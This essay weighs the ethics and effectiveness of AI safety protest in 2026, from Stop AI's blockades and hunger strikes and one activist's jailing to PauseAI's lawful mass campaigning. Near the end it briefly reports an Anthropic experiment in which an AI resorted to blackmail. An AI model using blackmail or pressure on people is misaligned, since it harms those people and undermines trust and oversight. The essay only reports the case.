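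The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, announced the verdict on 9 June 2026 and called it a "resounding message" against the idea that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end. Michael Foley, who prosecuted the case, said more cautiously that the jury had stayed focused on the facts and the law. Kaufmyn was surprised to lose on every count after Russell's testimony and told Gazetteer SF that the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans". She and Jenkins both read a good deal into the verdict, since a juror could agree with Russell about AI and still find that Kaufmyn had sat in a doorway and refused to move.

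### The sentence

Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail but would serve only seven, because each day served counted as two. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. The maximum sentence was a year, and Kaufmyn had guessed she would get about 30 days.

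She began her term on Friday, 14 August, aged 69. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) and other outlets said she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. That can be true only if "jailed" means serving a sentence, because Reichstadter had spent at least a night in the same county's jail the previous December, awaiting trial after an AI protest.

ynet reported that she did not really regret the blockade and quoted her as saying, "I'm not the one who should be in jail." She thought the executives who know the dangers and carry on should be there instead. She came closest to regret before the trial, when she said in an appeal to Kirchner that everyone could learn from past mistakes, but she was talking about the group's falling-out with him. She had protested for decades against nuclear weapons, American policy in Central America and other things, and said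 before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. Many accounts of civil disobedience treat that willingness as part of what distinguishes it from ordinary crime.

Her jailing reached a much larger audience than her trial had. When Stop AI invited the press to City Hall on the morning the trial opened, Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came. In August her story reached readers in Britain and Israel, and the American broadcaster Democracy Now! interviewed her by telephone from the jail. The novelty of a first jailing and her age probably account for much of this attention, so the next person to serve a week for the same offence may not get the same coverage.

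In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she began by warning that AI systems would eventually take control and might kill everyone, then turned to Israel's use of AI in Gaza, surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and mass shootings. She also said that the technology executives do not care about the risk because they expect to be uploaded to computers and made immortal. Listeners who already distrust technology companies may have agreed with much of this. But anyone new to extinction risk would have learned little about why AI might cause it, and the immortality claim gave sceptics an easy reason to stop listening.

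She promised to go on organising even from jail. The sentence may have influenced where Stop AI protests, since two of its best-known members had now been under orders to keep away from OpenAI. Kaufmyn said the group had begun shifting its protests towards City Hall before her order. She hoped to win over the city's supervisors, starting with the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, an acquaintance from her years at City College. In September, Reichstadter took his second hunger strike to City Hall.

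### The student occupation in Washington

Four days before Kaufmyn reported to jail, on 10 August 2026, students occupied OpenAI's office in Washington, D.C., for about two hours before they were forcibly removed. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that there were 13 of them.

Unlike a blockade, an occupation like this one puts protesters inside the building with the people they object to. The students also chose a different kind of target, the Washington office that handles OpenAI's lobbying, so disrupting it draws attention to the company's influence over lawmakers instead of its research. Police arrested thirteen people in one afternoon, about three times as many as would be arrested at Anthropic's door in November.

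Those 13 should not be added to the AI safety movement's total, however, because students who protest against AI may be worried about jobs, surveillance, war or the power of large companies without believing that AI might kill everyone. The protests on the day of Anthropic's stock market listing showed how much protesters' aims can differ.

### The listing-day protests at Nasdaq and Anthropic

On 19 November 2026 protesters blocked doors on both coasts. In New York, a group rushed the front entrance of the Nasdaq building in Times Square, and police quickly arrested at least four of them. According to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026), the group Stop Funding Billionaires objected that early investors could cash out while ordinary people's retirement savings, held in slower-moving index funds, would be exposed to any losses. Protesters were also angry about Anthropic's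 role in surveillance and military technology. Protecting pension funds and banning recursive self-improvement (RSI) are separate goals, and achieving one would do nothing for the other.

The San Francisco protest was mainly about RSI. More than 100 people rallied in the rain outside Anthropic's headquarters, although some had come to protest about other things, such as a possible AI bubble. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) noted that the protesters included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who runs the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, spoke to the crowd. At Kaufmyn's press conference before her trial, he had urged people to take nonviolent direct action.

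Around noon, dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway. Private security could not persuade them to leave, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026), an unsigned report that overlaps heavily with KQED's. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, one of those blocking the entrance, had sat with Reichstadter during his 2025 fast. She called the building a crime scene and said Anthropic was the company closest to achieving RSI. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety research group Palisade Research, wanted governments to forbid companies from developing technology that the companies themselves say endangers everyone.

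Unlike the blockade of OpenAI, this one took place on a working Thursday, the day of Anthropic's IPO and perhaps the most closely watched day in the company's history. It lasted about two and a half hours. By 2:30 p.m. much of the crowd had gone home, and Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reported at least four protesters in handcuffs, including Reichstadter. Those who remained chanted "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one person away. Police then stood in a line across the front door, while Stop AI's members kept walking around the building with their signs.

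Of the dozens who had been in the doorway, only about four were arrested, whether by choice or not, when the police moved in. The blockade had no visible effect on the listing, which was taking place on an exchange 2,500 miles away, but local coverage that day included the arrests.

The four had shut the front door of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. A police lieutenant, Mark Moreno, told Pho that they would get a ticket and a court date and then go free. Even a ticket can lead to jail, however. Kaufmyn had also received a citation at OpenAI's door, and it led to a jail term almost 18 months later.

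## The case for drastic nonviolent action

Stop AI expected from the beginning that its members would go to jail. Shortly before a sit-in at OpenAI's gate on 21 October 2024, one of the group's organisers explained the plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Members would block the gate, let the police arrest them, and return after each release until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity. If they won, the organiser thought, they might be free to block AI offices and data centres indefinitely.

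Stop AI claimed more boldly in its press release that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. The organiser thought a small blockade could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw attention, but that many communities would then have to act together to restrict the data, labour, hardware and uses that AI depends on. The organiser's account is more believable, because engineers can work from home and a model can train in a data centre hundreds of miles from a blocked office.

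Other protesters also hope that if a few people take a risk, more will see them and join, and the larger group can do what the few could not. Reichstadter told Morgan that he was not trying to reach everybody, only to find "a viable coalition of individuals who are willing to push back". Someone who talked to Trazzi before his fast thought he hoped others would follow, and Sheremet did. Trazzi later helped to organise Stop the AI Race, whose supporters rallied outside Anthropic and marched on OpenAI and xAI. The technology site Futurism reported his claim that this was the biggest AI safety protest in American history up to then. The fasts may have helped to gather that crowd, though a lawful march can also recruit people without a hunger strike beforehand.

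The protesters argue that a fast or a blockade can do what a petition can't. They say it proves they are sincere, troubles the people who work at the companies, and makes the subject hard to avoid. They also believe there is no time for anything slower.

### Proving that they mean it

Listeners have some grounds to discount warnings about extinction from the heads of AI companies. ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025) quotes a press report that the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI signed the 2023 statement on extinction while moving to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in new models. A sceptic can take such warnings as advertising for a powerful product, but a hunger striker has no product to advertise.

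Economists call an act a costly signal when it requires so much sacrifice that few people would fake it. A commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* argued against Reichstadter's fast but described it with this term. Stop AI's organiser made the same point about repeated arrests: "We are that serious about stopping AI development."

The argument assumes that the public doubts whether people who predict extinction believe it, that those who do are far more likely to starve themselves or go to jail than those who don't, and that other people's sincerity is a reason to look into what worries them. An example with invented numbers illustrates why hardship matters. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 sincere campaigners would fast for a month, but only 1 in 100,000 insincere ones. An observer who starts with even odds that a campaigner is sincere should raise them to 100 to 1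 after the fast. If 90 percent of sincere campaigners and 45 percent of insincere ones would sign a petition, a signature should raise the odds only to 2 to 1.

A hunger strike is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because people who sincerely but mistakenly believe it is would fast about as often as people who are right. The commenter also suspected that a striker might be fasting to prove loyalty to other AI safety radicals rather than to show what they believe about AI.

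The activists can reply that their fast is meant to draw attention to the risk, not to prove it, and that the evidence comes from elsewhere. Trazzi told reporters at the march that "the lab CEOs themselves" say the risk is real.

That is a good answer, but it depends heavily on what people find when they look. In its press release, Stop AI put the probability that artificial general intelligence would cause human extinction at more than 99 percent. The organiser defended the figure by arguing that nobody can prove such a system safe in advance, and that failures would build up over a long enough period. But a constant risk of 1 percent a year also passes 99 percent after about 460 years, and that would be a poor reason for an urgent blockade. One reader warned that only a fringe minority of experts, even among the worried ones, accept such a high figure, and that the group would look like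 cranks. The organiser broadly accepted the criticism. Another reader doubted that the public checks what experts think, and pointed to climate groups that had grown while talking about extinction.

### Troubling the staff

A few hours before he began his own fast, Trazzi said Reichstadter might have been right to choose Anthropic, though he agreed that it was more safety-conscious than its rivals. He expected a hunger striker at the entrance to start arguments inside the company because many of its employees cared about safety, and he thought removing the striker would start more. Trazzi believed that the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024 had come from such employees and from Amazon. He added that Amodei had spoken about the risks of AI so often that acting against the strike would make him look inconsistent.

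Frontier AI companies depend on skilled researchers who can leave. If many of them already partly agree with the protesters, and if watching someone suffer for a belief moves people who no longer respond to written arguments, then a fast could lead some researchers to quit or change what they demand of their company. Awkwardly, this would put the most pressure on companies with the most conscientious employees, and little or none on companies that hire people who don't care.

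A harder problem is that some of these employees are already convinced of the danger. One participant in the online argument over the strikes said that some people who work at DeepMind rate the danger even higher than Eliezer Yudkowsky does. They may stay because they think a careful person in the job is better than a careless one, or because they like the salary, and a hunger strike outside the office doesn't address either reason.

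A hunger strike could still help worried employees find one another. Someone who thinks they are alone in their doubts may keep quiet, but one downstairs gives colleagues an easy way to raise the subject. Even the sceptical participant could imagine this. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is evidence that researchers sometimes act on their doubts. But it came about a year after Reichstadter's fast there ended, so it does little to show that hunger strikes cause resignations.

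Appeals to conscience also depend on tone. At Stop AI's vigil outside City Hall at the end of 2025, members prayed for the people who work at AI companies and called their lives "sacred and important too". Reichstadter had hoped to find ten people of integrity at Anthropic, but when he ended his fast he wrote of a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race". An employee might think over the prayer, but would find it easier to resent the charge of conspiracy than to consider it.

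### Making the subject hard to avoid

Most people who hear that AI might kill everyone go on with their day. In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, the political scientist Markus Holdo (2026) borrows an explanation from the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, who argues that people often have a motive for staying ignorant of an injustice and that disruptive protest forces them to confront it. People have such motives with AI, since users like the products, investors own the shares, and hardly anyone wants to think about their children dying.

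If people are half-deliberately looking away, another report or open letter will not reach them. A blocked door might, if ignoring it is harder than asking about it and the people who ask come away worried. Wilkins reported that Reichstadter wanted his hunger strike to embody the threat to life he saw in the AI companies. Passers-by can see that a man is getting thinner even if they have no idea what to make of a 20 percent chance of extinction.

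Blockades can also draw attention through the courts. Reichstadter told KQED that Stop AI's blockades were the reason Sam Altman received a subpoena, and he was right about the order of events. The prosecution brought Stop AI a good deal of publicity. A lawful protest on the pavement would not have led to a trial, so there would have been no subpoena and no testimony from Stuart Russell explaining AI risk to a jury.

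But Matthew Hall, who moved Stop AI towards a broader message, thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". A critic of the 2025 fasts argued that people also pay attention to "luddites, lunatics, and crackpots", and that the movement should seek only attention that reflects well on it.

Stop AI's organiser offered a partial reply, citing a September 2023 AI Policy Institute poll in which 63 percent of Americans said that regulators should actively prevent the development of superintelligent AI. The organiser conceded that answering a poll takes little commitment and that most people did not yet feel strongly. But a blockade can show people who already agree that they, too, can act. This aim is more modest and more plausible than changing the minds of people who disagree, but it makes the worry about crackpots more serious, because lukewarm supporters are probably the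 easiest to put off.

### King's answer to people who counsel waiting

According to ArnoldIT, Reichstadter, Trazzi and Sheremet all believed that earlier protests had not gone far enough. Reichstadter wrote at the start of his 2025 fast, "Let us act as if this emergency is real". He had valued civil resistance for its speed well before he took up AI. In a video from the top of the Washington bridge he climbed in 2022, he called it the way to get "the radical change we need in the shortest time necessary". At Kaufmyn's press conference, David Krueger compared the situation to self-defence. Gazetteer SF quoted him as saying that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and expected everyone to accept it without resisting.

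The argument for drastic nonviolent action has three premises: AI may cause irreversible harm within years, ordinary politics is too slow or has already failed, and disruption works faster.

Martin Luther King Jr. gave the best-known answer to people who advise protesters to wait. In April 1963, eight white clergymen in Alabama called the demonstrations against segregation in Birmingham unwise and untimely, and urged Black residents to press their claims in the courts and in negotiations. King replied in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that his side had already negotiated, and that merchants had broken their promise to take down humiliating racial signs. He argued that direct action would create enough tension to force a community that had refused to negotiate to face the issue, and that "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". He was especially disappointed in white moderates who said they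 agreed with his goal but not his methods.

That last complaint is very close to Stop AI's about the rest of the AI safety movement. The organiser had seen "too many people standing on the sidelines" worrying that everyone could die soon. Waiting might be even worse in this case, because extinction, unlike a city's segregation, can't be corrected later.

But King had a stronger claim than Stop AI that ordinary channels were closed. Officials across the South kept most Black citizens from voting, and the injustice was visible to anyone. Stop AI's members can vote, lobby and publish. Connor Leahy, who directs the American branch of the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! the week Kaufmyn was jailed that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about these issues and are often very concerned when they do. He advised citizens to contact their lawmakers. If he is right, that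 channel is open and hardly anyone has used it. An activist could answer that if Congress still had not heard about the issues three years after the 2023 statement on extinction, ordinary methods had clearly failed.

Members of Stop AI also disagree about how much time is left. Kaufmyn saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. The organiser thought the idea of artificial general intelligence within a year made no sense, and based much of the case on harms AI was already causing. After Sam Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, asked people to stop saying that AI may kill everyone by 2027.

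If the deadline really is that close, disruption has to work quickly. Stop AI says on its website that nonviolent movements can succeed quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate", but gathering the group is usually the slow part. When a forum reader asked for the missing argument that disruption works, the organiser pointed to the British climate group Just Stop Oil and the Children's March in Birmingham, but had no time to write the argument out. The Children's March helped win concessions from Birmingham's business leaders within days, but it brought more than a thousand young people onto the streets and drew on churches and civil rights groups that had taken years to build. By comparison, about 20 Stop AI members came to Kaufmyn's press conference.

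### The OpenAI blockade by Rawls's standards

Many later writers on civil disobedience start from the account the philosopher John Rawls gave in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He treated it as public speech: people break the law out of conscience to ask the majority to change a law or policy that offends its own sense of justice. They may break one law to protest something else, so trespassing to demand a ban on AI can qualify. Rawls was writing about nearly just societies, where breaking the law needs a good reason, and he set several conditions for it.

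Stop AI easily meets the publicity condition. It gave the date, time and street address when it announced the October 2024 sit-in, and it announced the February 2025 blockade through a bullhorn.

The blockade meets the nonviolence condition, with a reservation. None of the four charges against Kaufmyn alleged violence, although the district attorney accused the protesters of endangering public safety. But Rawls thought that interfering with other people's liberties makes the appeal less clear, and that civil disobedience may warn people but must not threaten them. Chaining a closed office on one Saturday interfered with very little. The plan to keep returning until OpenAI gave in is much closer to a threat. The blockade therefore fits Rawls's theory partly because it was too small to force anyone to do anything, and it would have fit less well if it had achieved the aim stated in the press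 release.

The blockade does worst on **last resort**, Rawls's requirement that protesters first make normal appeals to the majority in good faith and fail. Stop AI had lawful alternatives, which is also a problem for its necessity defence. The founders could count other people's failed appeals as well as their own, including the 2023 letter asking for a pause. They could also cite Rawls's exception for cases so extreme that nobody need try only legal means first. Human extinction would surely qualify if it were likely and close, but many of the people Stop AI hopes to persuade don't yet believe that it is.

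Kaufmyn clearly met the condition of **accepting punishment**. *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI* (Shugerman, 2026) describes her on the eve of her surrender, which was also her birthday, stopping for coffee and doughnuts for her send-off at the courthouse. Her necessity plea is consistent with this condition, because a defendant can argue that she committed no crime and still serve the sentence if a jury disagrees. The organiser's hope that an acquittal would allow unlimited blockades fits less well. Such an outcome would also have undermined the argument from sincerity, because joining a blockade that carries no penalty is much weaker evidence of sincerity. Kirchner, who missed his court date, had not met the condition of accepting punishment.

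Rawls also wanted protest to target a substantial and clear injustice, such as denying a minority the vote, so that the majority could recognise it. This is a difficult test for Stop AI, because people disagree in good faith about whether AI might kill everyone. Reichstadter objected to the risk itself. He told Wilkins that none of the companies "have a right to do what they're doing", because they were consciously endangering him and his family. He can object to a serious risk that he never agreed to, just as a pedestrian can object to a drunk driver without proving that the driver will hit anyone. But most new technologies put some risk on people who did not agree to it, so he still has to show that this risk is unusually large, which depends on the same disputed facts.

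### Whether there is a duty to disrupt

Reichstadter told The San Francisco Standard that everyone who understands the danger has "some responsibility" to wake others up to it. The philosopher Candice Delmas defended a stronger version of that idea in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She argued that reasons philosophers have given for obeying the law, such as fairness, justice and the duty to help people in peril, can also require people to resist, sometimes by breaking the law.

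The duty to help people in peril, which Delmas calls Samaritan, fits the AI case best. It applies when others are in serious danger and someone can help them without unreasonable sacrifice. If AI companies are putting everyone in danger, a person who knows this has a duty to help within that limit. But going a month without food is a big sacrifice, and there are other ways to help. Leahy's briefings for lawmakers might save more people than a blockade, so the duty supports doing something about AI but not drastic action in particular.

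Delmas goes further than Stop AI, arguing that uncivil disobedience, which may be secret, offensive or in some circumstances even violent, can also be justified. After police warned that Kirchner might be dangerous, Stop AI declared itself "deeply committed to nonviolence and protecting human life" in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. A group that believes everyone's life is at stake needs a reason for ruling out violence. Its website gives a practical one, that nonviolent resistance is the only thing that works. The reason in the prayer at its vigil, that the lives of the people inside the buildings matter too, is better because it does not depend on results.

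Holdo applied the idea of a duty to Kaufmyn's case, asking whether citizens have a responsibility to stay docile, as he says the technology companies suggest, or to do what they can to disrupt. This choice leaves out people who campaign hard within the law. He also claimed that scholars of democracy have never seriously disputed the value of protest, and that even Thomas Hobbes believed subjects must always be able to revoke their consent. Hobbes let subjects resist a ruler who tried to kill them, but he denied that they could take back the authority they had given. Scholars who agree that protest is valuable still disagree about when it may become disruptive or coercive.

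Holdo's appeal to Jürgen Habermas is more convincing. In the early 1980s, when West Germans were blockading military bases over the deployment of American nuclear missiles, Habermas defended civil disobedience as part of a mature democracy. One of his concerns was that majority rule works partly because a later majority can reverse a bad decision, which makes it harder to rely on when a decision can't be reversed. Building an AI that escapes human control would be such a decision, and no electorate has voted for it. A worried minority therefore has a good claim to make everyone else stop and reconsider, but a much weaker claim to keep an office shut until the company gives in, because the minority would then be making the decision for everyone.

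## The case for lawful mass campaigning

Laiba Rehman put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could wipe out humanity within two years. She says in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* that she cries about it a few times a week. Her timeline is at least as short as Wynd Kaufmyn's, but Rehman hands out leaflets, gives public talks and volunteers for PauseAI, which forbids lawbreaking at its protests. Campaigners like her also want AI development halted. They think governments will have to do it and will act only when enough voters insist. They also think blockades and jail terms make those voters harder to recruit.

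### PauseAI's rules and its differences from Stop AI

PauseAI asks everyone at its protests to commit to a code of conduct. They promise to avoid physical or verbal aggression, to respect police and bystanders, and to obey the law. They also agree to follow police instructions that don't conflict with their rights or safety, and to report anyone who breaks the rules. Under this code, Kaufmyn could have protested outside OpenAI all day, but she would have had to move a few feet to the public pavement when officers told her to. A hunger strike would not break the code, so a PauseAI supporter who objects to hunger strikes needs another reason.

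PauseAI's code calls violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". After attacks on Sam Altman and his home in 2026, its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* added a moral objection, condemning such acts as wrong in themselves as well as contrary to the organisation's aims.

The two groups also have different goals. Stop AI seeks a permanent ban, while PauseAI Global, the international organisation, wants a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place. It describes itself as "not anti-technology". In its statement of values, PauseAI allows members to use AI. It also tells them to be "extra careful to not look crazy", because people often dismiss their concerns, and tactics such as chaining doors shut would make that advice hard to follow.

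Campaigners who obey the law still disagree about how polite to be. Holly Elmore, who expelled Stop AI's founders over their lawbreaking, later fell out with PauseAI's international leadership. That leadership publicly disendorsed the leaders of PauseAI US, a separate organisation, and condemned attacks on people's character as contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. Several commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as violence. One suggested that campaigners start boycotts and sue AI developers, which would be more combative than a rally but still lawful.

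### Giving officials a reason to act

In mid-2026, PauseAI's leaders set out their strategy in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk and mostly believes it. She does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry her own government is courting, and none of her constituents has written to her about AI. They saw something similar at their Brussels conference in February, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

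An Australian volunteer described the same problem in a comment on the essay's copy on the forum LessWrong, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. The volunteer spent about six hours on a first email to a politician and got a meeting with a staff member, who said that no constituent had ever raised AI. Surveys at the time showed that most Australians were worried about AI, but hardly any had told their representatives.

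Da Rui and Fournes, who worked in finance before he led PauseAI, compare politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market and keep the clients, but one who loses money alone gets fired. A politician who warns about extinction before it is respectable is exposed in the same way as the manager who loses alone, but is less exposed if thousands of ordinary people have already given the warning.

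The case for mass campaigning draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly's view that political leaders take notice of movements that show worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A hunger striker shows extraordinary commitment but is only one person. A mass campaign relies on numbers, which PauseAI tries to increase with an online tool that lets supporters email a representative in under a minute. The tool slightly weakens the argument that representatives take notice because constituents have given up time in busy lives to write, since a one-minute email takes much less of that time. Volunteers partly make up for this by meeting politicians in person, and in Germany they have briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag.

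Campaigners in the United States are taking the same approach. *PauseCon US* invited volunteers to Washington to learn how to lobby, meet with all of their congressional offices and finish with a demonstration outside the Capitol. Humans in Control, a cross-partisan group founded in January 2026, wants to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 election.

### Why lawful campaigners avoid arrest

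Many people cannot risk arrest. An immigrant could lose a visa, a lawyer could lose a licence, and a parent may have nobody else to collect the children. A movement that needs millions of supporters has to offer those people something they can do. PauseAI says anyone who wants a pause can contribute, whether they are worried about extinction, cyberattacks or democracy.

Even people who could take the risk usually don't take it alone. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their previous organising experience and ties to other participants, and less in the strength of their conviction. This is a problem for Stop AI's hope that strangers will see a few people take a risk and join them.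 It suggests building local groups first, although groups with strong enough friendships could later take up civil disobedience, as the Freedom Summer volunteers' allies did.

PauseAI is also so small that losing a few people could hurt it. It had spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries, and some of its local groups folded when one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away. Such groups would also struggle if an organiser went to jail or hospital. Even a short jail term can follow a long prosecution, as Kaufmyn's did, and the prosecution may harm a small group more than the jail term.

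Lawbreaking also tends to focus coverage on the protester, as it did with Kaufmyn. But after PauseAI's London march in February 2026, newspapers used photographs of its placards to illustrate articles about public concern over AI, so readers saw the demand for a pause without having to judge a defendant.

Keeping to the law only partly protects a group's reputation. After someone attacked Altman's home, Fortune profiled PauseAI and Stop AI together as groups facing questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry insiders who blamed the attack on the rhetoric of "doomers". Critics can make that charge against anyone who says AI might kill everyone, including peaceful campaigners. Da Rui and Fournes consider association with violence a potentially catastrophic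 threat to their movement and promise to disown any group that advocates violence.

The last argument is that a pause needs public support to last. If a blockade forced Anthropic to stop work, the company could start again once the protesters went home, and its rivals might never have stopped. A pause on frontier AI would have to bind many countries, perhaps for years, and survive elections that bring new parties to power. Voters who never agreed to it would soon elect someone to end it. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong public movement behind them. They think AI is different because companies and states have far more to gain by continuing, and that seems right.

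Drastic protest may still be useful. Da Rui and Fournes themselves say that radical activists can widen the range of opinions people will consider, and that a movement needs several kinds of organisation. PauseAI objects to one organisation trying to be both respectable and radical.

### The nuclear freeze as a model

*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) urged lawful campaigners to copy the American campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had made technical arguments about single weapons and often called for steps that only one side would take. A freeze was easy to understand and did not require America to disarm alone.

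Activists put the nuclear freeze proposal on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, where it won 59 percent of the vote in places that Ronald Reagan carried. Similar measures later passed almost everywhere they appeared, in votes covering about a third of the American electorate. On 12 June 1982, around a million people marched to Central Park in New York. The coalition included retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, labour unions and Catholic bishops.

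PauseAI follows the same reasoning in making a single demand, a pause under a treaty. Fournes says a movement needs one clear demand to gather around, although he would welcome other safety policies. A treaty also addresses the objection that China would win if the West stopped, much as Forsberg's two-sided freeze addressed fears about the Soviet Union.

But the two governments never adopted the freeze and went on building weapons. Historians still argue over how much the campaign contributed to later arms treaties. Although the freeze is good evidence that a simple demand can quickly gather a huge crowd, it is weaker evidence that a crowd can stop an arms race. The wider movement was also not entirely lawful. Two days after the Central Park march, police arrested more than 1,600 people who were blockading the United Nations missions of the nuclear powers.

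### The rallies of October to December 2026

On 20 October, Irreplaceable organised "Freeze AI Now" rallies in 50 American cities and campuses. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had started the nonprofit in August. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), the protesters wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules for developing and using AI. Two days before the rallies, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that students in Boston were calling for a national freeze and greater public oversight.

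The protests' geographic spread is more impressive than their turnout, judging by the one head count available. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, fewer than joined the doorway blockade at Anthropic a month later. Still, KQED sent a reporter and a photographer, so a small lawful rally can get local coverage without arrests.

The organisers raised extinction risk more prominently than the crowd did. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes AI company staff, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Three of its 22 partner organisations, Evitable, Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control, come from the AI safety movement. Most of the others campaign on issues such as climate, immigration, health care or women's rights. Signs in San Francisco read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech"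 and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Before the Boston walkout, NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) reported that speakers were expected to discuss jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety.

On 21 November, two days after the protest on Anthropic's listing day, PauseAI held what it called its largest rally so far, demanding a formal moratorium on advanced AI until verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls are in place. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put attendance at around 1,000, but the article is about a different march and mentions the rally only briefly, and the figure may be PauseAI's own. If the figure is roughly right, turnout has more than tripled since February, when PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 people at its London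 march. That crowd also included people from Pull the Plug, a British campaign for public control of AI.

Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, organised the third event. On 5 December hundreds of people followed giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, and police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon. The lawful march was a milder tactic than the blockades of London's bridges and roads that made Extinction Rebellion famous.

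The marchers wanted government controls on AI and on new data centres. Pull The Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, listed misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, pressure on public services and environmental damage, but did not mention human extinction. In *About Us*, the group asks the government to set up citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. These assemblies could vote for a pause, but they could also vote for cheaper AI in every hospital.

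A group of 35 people had come by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre near Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer and local councillor, worried about its water use after a severe drought. A speaker from east London objected to a data centre planned for the old Truman Brewery, in an area short of housing, and a student spoke about graduating into a weak economy. These accounts come from *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026), a report in the left-wing newspaper Socialist Worker that naturally dwells on capitalism and the housing crisis. Mills saw placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us", so at least some marchers had broader fears about AI.

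It is hard to say how many people at these events believe AI might kill everyone. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's essay, guessed that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. If that is true of a group whose main message is about the risk of extinction, the share of people concerned about extinction is probably lower at a march against data centres.

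Safety campaigners can still gain from such alliances, because frontier models need data centres and each one that local opposition stops slightly reduces the computing power available for training. But companies could settle many of these grievances without slowing down, by cooling their servers without local water, building in another country, or paying to retrain workers. Those measures might satisfy a marcher from Devon but would leave Rehman as frightened as before.

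The October coalition also leaned left, which is in tension with PauseAI's rule against partisan politics. The nuclear freeze won in districts that voted for Reagan. AI safety campaigners have found some allies on the right. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck had endorsed a declaration on AI alongside Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader. Irreplaceable's partners are not yet that politically diverse.

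### Whether involving the public is dangerous

Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the risks since 2016, argued in November 2026 that involving the public is less dangerous than her peers think. In 2022 she wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that ordinary people do not seem so hard to convince. Her peers' caution helps explain why the AI safety movement spent so long on private persuasion.

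One worry is that the message will change as it spreads. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a video by YouTube creator Drew Spartz about an AI resorting to blackmail in an Anthropic experiment did poorly at first. It reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in the company's research paper. Popular messengers may also not believe the message. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show that drew 1.8 million views, but Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

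A more serious worry is that someone else will take over the movement. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's essay passed on an argument from a private group chat that campaigners build up a lot of public anger about AI, which more skilful political operators then use for their own ends. For example, AI companies might set up a sham self-regulatory body, win it a seat on the panel that decides which research is safe, and use it to ban everyone else's research. The commenter compared this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain the railways but which the railways may have ended up using against competitors.

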